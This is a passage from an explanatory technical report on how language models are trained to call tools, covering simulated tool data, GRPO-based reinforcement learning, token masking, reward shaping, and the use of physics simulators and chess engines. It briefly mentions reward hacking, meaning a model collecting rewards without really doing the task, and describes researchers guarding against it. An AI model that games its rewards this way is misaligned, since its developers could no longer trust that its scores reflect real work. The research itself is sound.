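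Most developers have since moved away from having a model annotate its own training text. According to the survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026), later projects had stronger models write example conversations to train weaker ones, and added quality checks. Others reward success through reinforcement learning instead of training on example conversations. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) takes this approach, gradually removing a few worked examples from the prompt.

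## How are current models trained to use tools over many steps?

Toolformer could make only one call per input. An assistant that changes a flight booking has to find the customer's account, look up the booking, check the fare rules and then make the change, and most of these calls depend on the results of earlier ones. Developers usually train models for such tasks in two stages, first fine-tuning them on records of tasks solved with tools, then using reinforcement learning on the models' own attempts.

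### Recorded and simulated calls

Two projects soon after Toolformer greatly widened the range of tools. According to Lambert, Gorilla was trained to call 1,645 APIs (functions that one program offers to others) from three public collections of machine-learning software. ToolLLM covered more than 16,000 APIs of many kinds.

Good records of long tasks are scarce. A company can't let a partly trained model practise on a live airline booking system, and the logs of such a system contain private data. Several makers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have therefore built pipelines that simulate tool use.

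*Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes one of these pipelines. Moonshot collected more than 3,000 real tools that use the Model Context Protocol. It generated over 20,000 more by starting from broad fields, such as financial trading or robot control, and dividing them into narrower applications. It then set up thousands of simulated assistants with different system prompts and sets of tools. Each assistant received tasks, each with a rubric listing the criteria for success.

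In each run, one language model plays the assistant and another plays a user with a particular style of talking. A simulator replaces the tools and keeps track of state, so a booking that one call cancels stays cancelled in the next. It also sometimes returns errors or partial failures. A language model then judges the run against the rubric, and Moonshot keeps only the runs that pass.

One weakness of this method is that a simulator makes up the tools' replies. *SynthTools* (2025) tested a similar simulator on 20 tools from a benchmark in which ordinary code determines the correct replies. The simulator's reply matched in 151 of 161 cases. Most of the mismatches came from the order of checks, such as whether a tool verifies the user's identity before or after it validates the other inputs. That is probably accurate enough to teach a model the steps of a booking task, but less so for programming,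 where small differences in output matter. Moonshot therefore ran programming tasks in sandboxes, isolated environments that run real code, and judged the results partly by whether the software passed its tests.

To avoid inventing impossible tasks, *K2-Horizon* (2026) first maps how the tools depend on one another, for example where one tool's output is a required input for another. Each task is a path through this map, so it can't require a tool that doesn't exist. The model that plays the user sees the assistant's replies but not its reasoning or tool calls, so it can't react to information that a real user wouldn't have.

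Training on simulated runs carries over to tests. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) says that such data alone, without dedicated reinforcement learning, brought a model to 60 points on Tau²-Bench, a test of customer-service tasks such as changing airline bookings. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on invented tasks alone substantially raised a fine-tuned model's scores on Tau²-Bench and on two tests with MCP tools. The invented tasks were hard. An experimental version of the model, which had been trained only on search and coding tasks, solved 12% of them, and the best closed models solved at most 62%.

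Some developers now introduce tool use before fine-tuning. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports adding records of agents at work during mid-training, a late phase of training on general text. *K2-Horizon*'s developers use simulated runs at the same stage.

### Reinforcement learning with real calls

A model that learns only from records imitates the calls in them, whether or not they suit its own strengths. Reinforcement learning starts from the model's own attempts. One round goes roughly as follows:

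1. The model attempts a problem with a known answer several times, often 8 or 16.
2. Whenever an attempt contains a complete tool call, the harness runs the call and appends the result, as it would for a real user.
3. A program scores the finished attempt, usually by comparing its final answer with the known one.
4. The software turns each score into an advantage, a number that is positive if the attempt did better than expected and negative if it did worse.
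5. Training makes the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more probable and the tokens in attempts with a negative advantage less probable.

In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, "better than expected" means better than the other attempts at the same problem. If R is an attempt's reward, its advantage is

A = (R − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If two of four attempts are right and earn 1, and the other two earn 0, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5. The advantages are then +1 for the right attempts and −1 for the others. PPO, an older algorithm, uses a second neural network to estimate the expected reward.

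An attempt mixes tokens that the model wrote with tokens that came from a tool. When a calculator returns 452057915 in a successful attempt, training on the whole text would also make those nine digits more probable, and the model would partly learn to predict the calculator's output instead of asking for it. The software therefore marks each token with m = 1 if the model wrote it and m = 0 if a tool supplied it. Training then uses only the first kind:

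loss = sum of (m × token's loss) / sum of m.

With masking, a tool's output stays in the context and influences what the model writes next, but training doesn't adjust the model to be more or less likely to produce that output.

### ReTool: learning to use a code interpreter

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ReTool*, trained the open model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to solve competition mathematics problems with Python. They first fine-tuned it on a collection of written solutions, which they had automatically rewritten to replace hand calculations with code and its output. They discarded any rewritten solution with a wrong final answer.

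During reinforcement learning, the harness runs each block of code in a sandbox and returns the output or the error message. The reward is +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. Feng and colleagues chose not to reward code just for running, partly to discourage reward hacking, in which a model collects rewards without doing the task well.

They also trained a version without the interpreter, which had its own fine-tuning stage on written solutions. The scores are averages over 32 runs of each year's AIME competition:

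| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.7% | – |
| Fine-tuning with code only | 40.9% | 34.5% |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, text only | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with code | 67.0% | 49.3% |

Practising with the interpreter raised the 2024 score by 26 points over fine-tuning with code alone. The full system needed 400 training steps, while the text-only version needed more than 1,000. The full system scored 27 points higher than the text-only version for 2024, but only about 13 points (four problems out of 30) higher for 2025.

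During training, the model's answers shrank from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000 as programs replaced long calculations, even though the programs became nearly five times as long. By the end, about 98% of answers contained code. The reward doesn't penalize unnecessary calls, so training didn't encourage the model to work out easy steps without code, which can contribute to tool overuse.

### Search-R1: learning to search

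*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to a search engine, without a fine-tuning stage. The prompt tells the model to reason first and to write a query between two markers if it lacks some knowledge, and it allows any number of searches. The harness returns three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia for each query. If the model writes neither a query nor an answer, the harness inserts "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." and lets it continue. The reward is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

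Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on two sets of questions and tested them on those two and five others. The table gives average accuracy over all seven and, for the trained models, shows the better of two starting points:

| Method | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 13.4% | 18.1% |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 22.9% | 27.6% |
| Standard retrieval, without training | 27.0% | 30.4% |
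| Search-R1 | 32.5% | 43.1% |

In standard retrieval, the system searches once with the user's question and puts the results in the prompt. This works less well for a question like "When did the president who set the two-term precedent take office?", because the useful second query depends on what the first one finds.

Search helped most with obscure facts. On PopQA, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 20.2% after reinforcement learning without search and 45.7% with Search-R1. On the better-known facts in TriviaQA, the scores were 53.9% and 63.8%.

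Jin and colleagues also trained the larger model without masking the retrieved passages, and its average was 34.3%, compared with 43.1% with masking. The model searched more often as training went on. Its answers first became shorter as it dropped filler text, then longer, mainly because they contained more retrieved passages.

ReTool and Search-R1 learn from one score for the final answer. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) argue in *ToolRL* that this is too coarse for tasks with several tools and many inputs. A wrong answer after six calls lowers the probability of all six, even if five were right. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) instead derives a rubric for each task that covers intermediate goals, required steps and forbidden steps. One task forbids the agent to use a transcription tool on audio longer than 90 seconds, and a check of the final answer alone could miss a violation.

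### Training without prepared solutions

The *ReTool* fine-tuning stage needs thousands of prepared solutions, which are expensive to make and may limit the model to the patterns in them. *ToRL* (Li, Zou and Liu, 2025) skipped this stage and began reinforcement learning from Qwen2.5-Math base models, which had no instruction training. The share of answers with code rose from 40% to 80% in the first 100 training steps. The 7-billion-parameter version solved 13 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems (43.3%), compared with 8 for Qwen's own instruction-trained model with Python.

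Calling the interpreter also slowed training. A step took 118 seconds without the interpreter, 237 seconds with one call allowed per answer and 288 seconds with two. In the smaller model, allowing a second call raised average accuracy by about two points. Li and colleagues also tried subtracting 0.5 from the reward when code failed to run, but accuracy did not improve. They suspect that the penalty encouraged the model to write very simple programs.

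*In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models* describes a method (ICRL) in which the model trains first with three worked examples in the prompt, then with two, then with none. The results are sensitive to this schedule. Adding a stage with one example reduced accuracy on TriviaQA from 75.4% to 20.8%.

ICRL's main result is an average of 49.1% on five question sets, compared with 38.2% for Search-R1, both with 7 billion parameters. This comparison overstates ICRL's advantage because it uses scores from the weaker version of Search-R1. Jin and colleagues' better version averages 41.6% on the same five sets. The scores used in the comparison also match those that Jin and colleagues measured with Wikipedia from 2018, whereas the ICRL paper says its models searched Google, so part of the lead may come from the search engine.

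ICRL also seems to add little on mathematics. Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, scored 64.1% on AIME 2024 and 51.7% on AIME 2025 after ICRL training. With Python and no extra training, it scored 62.1% and 51.9% in *PRUNETIR* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026), though the settings may differ from those in the ICRL experiment. ReTool's scores were close to ICRL's, at 67.0% and 49.3%, but they came from an older model four times the size, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ICRL.

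### Why long attempts destabilise training

Training often becomes unstable when a model can make many tool calls in a row. *SimpleTIR* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) traces this to the tools' output, which can look very unlike the text the model learned from. After reading such output, the model generates more random tokens, which then become part of the context for the next turn. In one example, the model started normally but was writing nonsense by the fourth turn. Masking the tool output in the training loss doesn't prevent this, because the output still influences the text the model writes.

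A few improbable tokens can dominate a training update. PPO and GRPO scale each token's adjustment by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, so a token whose probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand has a ratio of 100. Both algorithms cap the effect of a high ratio when the advantage is positive but not when it is negative, so a failed attempt full of strange tokens can produce a huge adjustment. Training also penalizes the sensible tool calls that came before those tokens, which pushes the model towards single-turn attempts.

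Xue and colleagues found that unstable training often shows up as a "void turn", in which the model writes neither a complete block of code nor a final answer. They leave any attempt with a void turn out of the update. More direct remedies, such as removing attempts with improbable tokens or very high ratios, didn't stabilise training. With the void-turn filter, a 7-billion-parameter base model scored 50.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 22.1% for a text-only baseline.

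### How a bonus can punish correct answers

Lin and Xu, whose theorems concern what a tool makes reachable, also tried to make their model call the tool earlier. At first they slightly raised the reward for a correct attempt with code if its first call came earlier than in the group's other correct attempts, and slightly lowered it if the call came later, but training soon collapsed.

The cause is the normalisation in GRPO. Suppose that all four attempts at a problem are correct:

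| Attempt | Reward for the answer | Bonus | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +0.10 | 1.10 | +1.26 |
| B | 1 | +0.05 | 1.05 | +0.63 |
| C | 1 | −0.05 | 0.95 | −0.63 |
| D | 1 | −0.10 | 0.90 | −1.26 |

The mean total is 1.00 and the standard deviation is 0.079, so D's advantage is −0.10 / 0.079 = −1.26. Training makes C and D less probable although both are correct. In the earlier group with two right and two wrong answers, a wrong answer had an advantage of −1, so D is penalized more for its late call than a wrong answer was there. Making the bonuses ten times smaller would not change the advantages, because the differences from the mean and the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor. Without the bonuses, all four totals would be equal and the group would have no effect on training.

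ICRL's reward has a similar weakness. It combines a score for correctness with a smaller one for format, and answering without a search lowers the reward by 0.02. If seven of eight attempts search and one doesn't, and all are correct and otherwise well-formed, the GRPO formula gives the attempt without a search an advantage of −2.65. Even such a small penalty can therefore strongly discourage the model from answering from memory.

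Lin and Xu's remedy, Advantage Shaping Policy Optimization (ASPO), leaves the reward alone. The software first computes the ordinary advantage from correctness, then adjusts it for correct attempts that contain code:

A = A₀ + clip(δ × (p − mean p) / mean L, −k·A₀, +k·A₀).

Here A₀ is the ordinary advantage, p is the position of the attempt's first call, and L is the attempt's length. The means are taken over the group's correct attempts that use code. δ is negative, so an early first call raises the advantage, and "clip" limits the adjustment to a fraction k of A₀.

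Suppose a group has two correct and two wrong attempts, so that A₀ = 1 for the correct ones. The correct attempts average 6,000 tokens and make their first tool calls at tokens 1,000 and 4,000. With δ = −2 and k = 0.7, the adjustments are +0.5 and −0.5, so the advantages become 1.5 and 0.5. Training then makes both attempts more probable, with a stronger push for the one that made its first call earlier. Because k is below 1, the adjustment can't turn a positive advantage negative. When all the attempts are correct, A₀ is zero, so the adjustment is also zero.

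### What the extra calls were worth

ASPO made the model call tools earlier and more often. On AIME 2025, the average position of the first call moved from about token 4,000 to about token 1,000, and the number of code rounds per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3. On the last AIME 2025 problem, the median number of calls rose from 2 to 13, and a quarter of the attempts made more than 20. Accuracy did not change beyond measurement noise.

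On this test, the two additional rounds per problem produced no average gain. They may have helped on some problems and hurt on others, and 30 problems are too few to reveal a small gain. Lin and Xu read a sample of the answers and found no trivial code inserted just to earn the bonus. The model was using Python for real steps, but it could evidently do those steps just as well in text. The original model would be better for a user who has to wait and pay for each round.

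Other results suggest that a few tool calls help more than many do. Li and colleagues' model gained two points from a second call, and Xue and colleagues saw gains as they raised the limit from one turn to five. Zhang and colleagues found that wrong answers tend to come with more failed calls. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B averaged 14.6 failed calls on problems it got wrong and 2.0 on problems it got right. Hard problems probably cause both failed calls and wrong answers, so this difference alone doesn't show that failed calls lead to wrong answers.

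They also tested a remedy, which provides stronger evidence. Once a call succeeds, their software deletes the failed attempts before it from the context. If the model is still stuck after a few tries, the software goes back to the point before the error and has the model write a new call. If that keeps failing, the model has to continue without the tool for a while. With no further training, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 72.7%, and the average number of calls fell from 7.7 to 4.2.

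### What the laboratories have disclosed

The developers of the strongest closed models have published less about this training than the makers of open-weight models. OpenAI has said that it trained o3 and o4-mini, released in 2025, to call tools within their chain of thought. Lambert calls o3 a "substantial step-change" in how models combine reasoning with many tool calls. Anthropic says in its developer guide that it trained Claude on successful runs with its standard tools. The two companies' statements don't cover the choice of tasks, the rewards or the amount of practice. Li and colleagues make a similar complaint about Qwen's mathematics models, whose developers used reinforcement learning after fine-tuning but gave few details of how they incorporated the tool.

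Reports on open-weight models are more specific. *GLM-4.5* (2025) reports that its developers focused reinforcement learning on web search and programming because software can check the results. For search, they built questions from chains of linked facts and from web pages with some details obscured, so that no single page gives the answer. For programming, they used real change requests from GitHub, along with tests that a correct solution must pass. Its successor, *GLM-5* (2026), drops an earlier method in which the model learned partly from its own outputs. It uses asynchronous training on long tasks instead, so that the model learns continuously as it works through them.

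*Kimi K2* describes a similar set of programming tasks, with more than 10,000 sandboxes running at once. Moonshot chose mathematics and logic problems that the fine-tuned model solved some of the time, because problems that are always or never solved teach little. It also limited the tokens for each type of task and penalised answers that exceeded the limit, which encourages brevity.

Even detailed reports may not explain where a model's habits come from. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) compared how models use tools and found that a later reasoning version of Kimi K2 was the non-Anthropic model most similar to Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one exchange request, both models began by looking up the customer by email, an optional step, while GPT-5 went straight to the lookup by name and postcode. The paper raises the possibility that Kimi inherited such habits from Claude. According to the *Kimi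 K2* report, Moonshot used its own earlier model and other in-house models to write candidate answers for fine-tuning. Training on similar simulated tasks could also produce similar habits, so the resemblance alone doesn't show that Kimi got them from Claude.

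## Can a model use a game engine or physics simulator to reason?

A game engine or physics simulator needs a complete description of a situation in a fixed format. The chess engine Stockfish needs the square of every piece and the side to move. The physics simulator MuJoCo needs the shape, mass, position and velocity of every object. A user's question usually contains the expression a calculator needs, but someone who asks which of two sleds will go faster supplies almost none of what MuJoCo needs, so the model has to fill in the rest.

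The result also takes more interpretation than a calculator's answer. A simulator returns the position of each object at each moment, and a chess engine returns a move and a score without explaining them. The model therefore has to work out what the result means, in addition to stating the problem formally before the call.

### From a physics question to a simulation

*Mind's Eye* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system of this kind, built mostly at Google. In one of its questions, two baseballs, one heavier than the other, fall from the same height. GPT-3 answered that the heavier ball lands first. Chain of thought didn't help, because the model wrote that the acceleration is mg/m and that this is greater than g, although the mass cancels out and the two are equal.

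Mind's Eye answers the question in four steps:

1. A small language model, the converter, translates the question into a scene file for MuJoCo. The question gives only a comparison, so the converter writes a mass of 10 for the heavier ball and 1 for the lighter.
2. MuJoCo runs the scene.
3. A manager program picks out the quantity that matters, here acceleration, and fills in a template: "X and Y will have the same acceleration."
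4. The manager adds this sentence to the prompt after the word "Hints:", and GPT-3 completes the answer.

The core of such a scene file looks like this, with invented sizes and positions:

```xml
<body name="X" pos="0 0 5">
  <freejoint/> <geom type="sphere" size="0.04" mass="10"/>
</body>
<body name="Y" pos="1 0 5">
  <freejoint/> <geom type="sphere" size="0.04" mass="1"/>
</body>
```

The converter, which has 1.5 billion parameters, translates every question into a scene file for the simulator, so GPT-3 neither decides to use the simulator nor writes the call. Liu and colleagues trained the converter on 200,000 pairs of questions and scene files, which they generated from templates.

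They tested the system on UTOPIA, a benchmark of their own with 39 types of question about motion, friction, free fall, thrown objects, collisions and slopes. The questions contain comparisons instead of numbers, so a model can't answer them by putting values into a formula. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

| Model | No examples, alone | No examples, simulation | Five examples, alone | Five examples, simulation |
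|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion parameters | 15.1 | 29.8 | 36.4 | 46.7 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 24.0 | 51.9 | 38.2 | 84.2 |
| InstructGPT, 175 billion | 50.3 | 84.3 | 68.6 | 99.1 |

InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. With five examples in the prompt, the smallest model using a simulator beat a model more than 100 times its size that had no simulator. Without examples, the comparison is not very informative, because random guessing among "X", "Y" and "the same" would be right a third of the time.

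The benchmark heavily favours the simulator, and the experiment mostly measured whether a model can read a hint and use it. MuJoCo generated both the hints and the correct answers, so an accurate hint nearly gives the answer. The converter had trained on templates for all 39 question types, so it never had to describe an unfamiliar kind of scene. Replacing it with a converter a fifth of its size lowered the 175-billion-parameter model's score only from 84.2% to 82.1%.

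Even with a hint from the simulation, the model could answer wrongly. In one failure, X had the greater speed after a collision according to the hint, but the model answered "Y". In another, two objects fell from different heights, and the manager reported that their acceleration was the same, which was true but didn't settle which would land first. When the researchers deliberately falsified the hints, the 175-billion-parameter model scored 39.6% with five examples, about the same as with no simulation.

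### Finding quantities that nobody states

Textbook problems can ignore friction, but in a real scene it often determines the outcome, and no one has measured it. SimLM, a 2023 system, paired a language model with a simulator for simple projectile motion and gave the model examples from earlier successful runs. *LLMPhy* (Cherian, Corcodel and colleagues, 2024) addresses scenes whose physical properties are unknown.

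In their main test, TraySim, the model watches a video of a pusher hitting a tray of bottles, glasses and similar objects. It then sees a new arrangement of the same types of object and has to predict which will stay upright after another push. Each of the three types of object has four hidden properties (friction, stiffness, damping and inertia), so the model has twelve numbers to find.

The model writes a program that sets these numbers to its best guesses, and the simulator runs it. Software compares the simulated paths with the paths in the video and puts the error into the next prompt. The model then revises its guesses. Suppose that a single bottle starts sliding at 1 metre per second and that the first guess for its friction coefficient μ is 0.2. The bottle should slide

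d = v² / (2μg) = 1 / (2 × 0.2 × 9.81) ≈ 0.25 metres.

If it slides only 0.17 metres in the video, the friction coefficient μ must be about 0.3. When several objects collide and topple, no such formula exists, so the model instead tries a value, runs the simulation and corrects the value.

When the error is small enough, the model reconstructs the new arrangement from images in a similar loop, and the simulator runs the push. Cherian and colleagues report 6–12% higher accuracy than two standard trial-and-error search methods, Bayesian optimisation and CMA-ES. Those methods search without using what the twelve numbers mean, whereas a language model can use the name `sliding_friction` and what it has learned about friction to decide whether to raise that value. OpenAI's o1 also found good values more effectively than the weaker GPT-4o. However, the researchers took the objects' paths in TraySim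 directly from the simulator, so the system did not have to do the hard step of tracking them in the video.

### Making a simulation readable

A few seconds of simulation can produce thousands of coordinates, from which a model may fail to detect that a ball touched a cushion before it dropped into a pocket. In *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces*, Memery and Subr (2026) translate such records into short lists of named events. A person or a language model supplies labels such as "cushion rebound" or "ball collision". A language model then writes and rewrites small programs to detect each event, and an evolutionary search keeps the programs whose output best distinguishes one simulation from another.

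They tested the event lists on three games, with up to ten attempts at each puzzle. In PHYRE, the model places a ball so that two other objects touch. In I-PHYRE, it removes blocks at the right times so that a red object falls out of the scene. In PoolTool, it chooses a shot that pots the 9-ball. After each attempt, the model received either images of what had happened or a list of events. These are the success rates, with labels written by people:

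| Model and feedback | PHYRE | I-PHYRE | PoolTool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5 2B, images | 8.1% | 21.1% | 33.3% |
| Qwen-3.5 2B, events | 9.3% | 36.1% | 70.0% |
| Qwen-3.6 27B, images | 13.2% | 45.4% | 49.4% |
| Qwen-3.6 27B, events | 22.2% | 55.5% | 86.5% |

In pool, a 2-billion-parameter model given events did far better than a 27-billion-parameter model given images. Both used the same simulator, so the gain came entirely from how the program reported its result. The comparison didn't include raw coordinates, so it doesn't show how badly models read those. PHYRE stayed hard for every model. The detectors work only in the game for which the search produced them, and some were faulty, such as one that reported a rolling ball at every time step.

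### Choosing the experiment

In Mind's Eye, the simulator runs once per question. *PhysMent* (Chan, Jha and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models 26 tools for working inside MuJoCo and let them experiment. A model can apply a force, advance time, read a velocity or add an object. The 105 scenes don't give the quantities needed for an answer. In one, the model has to find which of several spheres is hollow by watching how they roll, and in others it has to find the angle at which an object starts to slide down a slope.

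The second problem calls for a series of tests, each depending on the result of the last. A model could try 22.5 degrees, then 11 or 34 depending on whether the object slid, and so on. Starting from a range of 45 degrees, six such tests narrow the answer to less than one degree. At one test per round, that exceeds the experiment's smallest budget of five rounds.

Allowing more rounds helped some models but not others. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy rose from 29.5% with five rounds to 66.7% with twenty, and Kimi K2.5's rose from 27.4% to 56.2%. GPT-5.5 stayed at about 50%. Runs that ended without an answer counted as wrong, so part of the rise may come from models having enough rounds to finish. But some models stopped too early. Asked about the sliding angle, one used only two of its five rounds and answered with the slope's current angle, without testing whether anything slid.

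Chan and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is the experimental procedure, not the physics. Their evidence is the "Hard Single" category, which needs one physical concept but a long series of steps. GPT-5.5 scored 36.7% there, and four of the other models scored below 7%. But the "Hard Multi" scenes need equally long procedures and more concepts, and GPT-5.5 scored 66.7% on those. The Hard Single scenes are about ladders, torque and angular momentum, so their topics may explain the low scores equally well. The researchers also later found that the automatic marking had wrongly rejected 150 answers, about 5% of the total, because of rounding or wording.

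### A call to Stockfish

Chess positions already have a standard formal notation, called FEN. Suppose White has a king on g1 and a rook on a1, and Black has a king on g8 behind pawns on f7, g7 and h7. A model with access to Stockfish could write this call:

```json
{
  "name": "stockfish",
  "input": { "fen": "6k1/5ppp/8/8/8/8/8/R5K1 w - - 0 1" }
}
```

The string lists the rows of the board from Black's side to White's. Capital letters are White's pieces, small letters are Black's, and digits count empty squares, so `5ppp` means five empty squares and three black pawns. The `w` means that White moves next. The harness passes the string to Stockfish and returns:

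```json
{ "best_move": "a1a8", "score": "mate in 1" }
```

The rook goes from a1 to a8 and gives checkmate, because Black's own pawns block the king's escape. In less decisive positions, the engine gives its score in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The chess site Lichess converts centipawns into a chance of winning with this formula:

Win % = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × centipawns)) − 1)

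An advantage of one pawn (100 centipawns) comes to 59%, and an advantage of five pawns to 86%.

Each part of this exchange can fail even when the engine works perfectly. If the last pawn is on h6 and the model writes it on h7, Stockfish reports mate in one, but in the real game the king escapes to h7. Changing `w` to `b` makes the engine return Black's best move instead of White's. Both strings are valid, so a format check would accept them. The engine's output doesn't explain the move, so the model has to. It may correctly point to the pawns, or it may write that the rook attacks a queen that isn't on the board.

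### How well language models play without an engine

Only a few years ago, language models could not reliably play even tic-tac-toe. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, had several recent models each play 32 games against eight engines of different strengths, without outside help. They estimated ratings on the scale that Lichess uses for fast games:

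| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| Median grandmaster | 2,730 |
| Median FIDE master (two titles below grandmaster) | 2,470 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2,071 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,822 |

A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. By that formula, Gemini 3.1 Pro would score about 4.5 points in 100 games against the median grandmaster. It would beat most amateurs. The margin of error from 32 games is wide, but not wide enough to account for a 500-point gap.

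Gemini 3.1 Pro's first choice was a mistake in 11% of 1,000 positions from ordinary human games. A mistake is a move that lowers the chance of winning by at least ten percentage points compared with Stockfish's choice. At that rate, a model makes about four mistakes in a 40-move game, and a strong opponent needs only one to win. Stockfish runs on an ordinary laptop and would catch nearly all of them, so the gain from a single tool call is very large.

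### Putting an engine's moves into words

A recommended move helps a player once. An explanation could help in the positions that follow. Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, had Stockfish analyse 100 puzzles and list its best move against each of the opponent's three strongest replies at every turn. OpenAI's o3 then described this tree of moves in prose. Two models played the puzzles with different kinds of help, and Stockfish rated their final positions from 0 to 1:

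| Help | o3 as player | gpt-oss-120b as player |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.622 | 0.195 |
| Names of the puzzle's themes, such as "fork" | 0.611 | 0.320 |
| Stockfish's tree as data | 0.851 | 0.602 |
| o3's description of the tree | 0.813 | 0.580 |
| Stockfish itself as player | 0.877 | 0.877 |

The prose lost only a little of the engine's information, and it grew much more slowly than the data as the tree widened. With the tree as data, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.602, well short of the best possible score. The test chose the opponent's replies by the same rule as the tree, so the prompt should have contained the right answer to nearly every move. The model therefore often failed to find or follow the right branch.

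Thirty students also played puzzles from a chess book. They scored 0.437 without help, 0.531 with the book's explanations, and 0.513 with o3's descriptions. When the opponent always made the strongest reply, students did slightly better with o3's descriptions than with the book's explanations (0.604 against 0.573). The book apparently prepared players better for other replies.

Bhaskar and colleagues built QUEEN, a single network that joins the neural network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero to a small general-purpose language model. Extra layers let the language model read the engine network's internal activations as it generates each token, without writing a tool call, much like the built-in arithmetic modules described earlier. Over seven rounds of training, the system analysed the positions after its own candidate moves, merged the analyses into one explanation and learned from the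 result, while Stockfish filtered out bad moves. QUEEN's rating rose from 1,782 to 2,697, just below that of the median grandmaster.

The explanations did not improve to match. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, gave QUEEN 2.76 out of 5 for describing chess ideas correctly, compared with 3.61 for the judge's own explanations and 3.30 for Gemini's. A model may favour its own writing, but Bhaskar and colleagues also report that QUEEN names tactical patterns that aren't there, and that merging one analysis into the next can pass these errors on. Stockfish, which can check moves, can't check written explanations of why they are good.

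### Learning the search instead of calling for it

Chess engines judge each position and search through possible continuations. A language model could learn to do both. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) with MAV, a transformer with 2.7 billion parameters. They trained it from scratch on chess and three other games written as text, so it can't hold a conversation. Given a position and a move, it writes out the new position, the legal moves and its estimate of the chance of winning after each one.

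In their external search, a separate program builds a tree of positions, with MAV in the roles that a game engine would normally fill. In each simulation, the program starts from the current position and follows moves that look promising or that it has rarely tried. When it reaches a new position, it asks MAV for the board, the legal moves and their values, and passes the best value back up the tree. After a set number of simulations, it picks a move. No outside engine takes part:

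| Player | Estimated rating |
|---|---|
| MAV alone | 2,923 |
| MAV, 100 simulations | 2,988 |
| MAV, 500 simulations | 3,131 |
| MAV, 2,000 simulations | 3,209 |
| Stockfish, top level, two seconds a move | 3,474 |

These ratings come from a list for engines that play fast games, and they use a different scale from the Lichess figures above. Schultz and colleagues warn that the search versions are too slow to play at that speed, so their ratings are not exact.

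In internal search, no outside program builds the tree. The team fine-tuned MAV to write the whole search as text in a single output. One example has Black choosing among three moves. MAV first estimates Black's chance of winning after each, then writes out the resulting position and estimates White's chance after the best reply:

| Black's move | First estimate for Black | White's best reply | White's chance | Revised estimate for Black |
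|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen to d6 | 0.55 | Queen takes queen | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Queen takes pawn on g6 | 0.52 | Knight to f4 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Rook to e2 | 0.50 | Knight to f4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The revised estimate is one minus White's chance. Looking one move ahead changes the choice from the first move to the second, the only one that wins.

Internal search improved playing strength modestly, by at most 60 rating points, based on a chart in the first version of *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) that shows all the internal-search results between about 2,870 and 2,930. External search added 286 points. Under the rating formula, a 60-point advantage gives an expected score of 59%, and a 286-point advantage gives 84%.

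Much of that difference comes from the number of positions searched. The largest internal search looked at four moves, then four replies to each, which makes 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 positions. External search with 100 simulations examined up to 100 positions and gained 65 points, so internal search doesn't look less efficient per position. But the model has to write the whole internal search in one output. A chess position typically has about 35 legal moves, so searching 21 positions already means writing more than 700 moves with their values. Lin and Xu describe the same heavy token use for calculations written out as text. Stockfish can examine millions of positions in response to a call of a few dozen tokens.

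The experiment shows that a network can learn a great deal of what an engine computes, but MAV learned its chess values from Stockfish's evaluations. In Hex, MAV had not been trained well enough to track the board, so the search used a conventional program for the rules. In chess, MAV updated the board correctly on essentially every test position from ordinary play and on 99.6% of randomly generated boards. The search program discards output that breaks the required format, but it would accept a correctly formatted description of the wrong board, just as a miscopied FEN string would go undetected.

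General-purpose models can also learn to simulate simple worlds in their reasoning. *Dyna-Mind* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 solves Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes in a maze, almost perfectly, and credits this to the model's ability to track the state of the maze as it reasons. The model did not correctly simulate ALFWorld, the household text game. Sokoban has a small grid and a few exact rules, while a household has many objects that the model can't see until it opens a cupboard.

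### Where an engine helps most

A language model doesn't need to be good at chess to describe a position to a chess engine. It only has to copy the position correctly into a FEN string, which contains everything that matters. An engine such as Stockfish can then do the search, which is the part the model lacks. Whether a chess test should allow the model to call an engine depends on what the test's designers want to measure.

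In physics, a model usually lacks measurements of the scene. Current models can state the laws of motion, and MuJoCo applies them without arithmetic errors, but neither provides the friction of a particular tray. The simulator in LLMPhy was useful only because the model could compare its guesses with a video. Without such a measurement, a model has to invent the missing numbers, and the simulator will return a precise result for a scene that differs from the real one.

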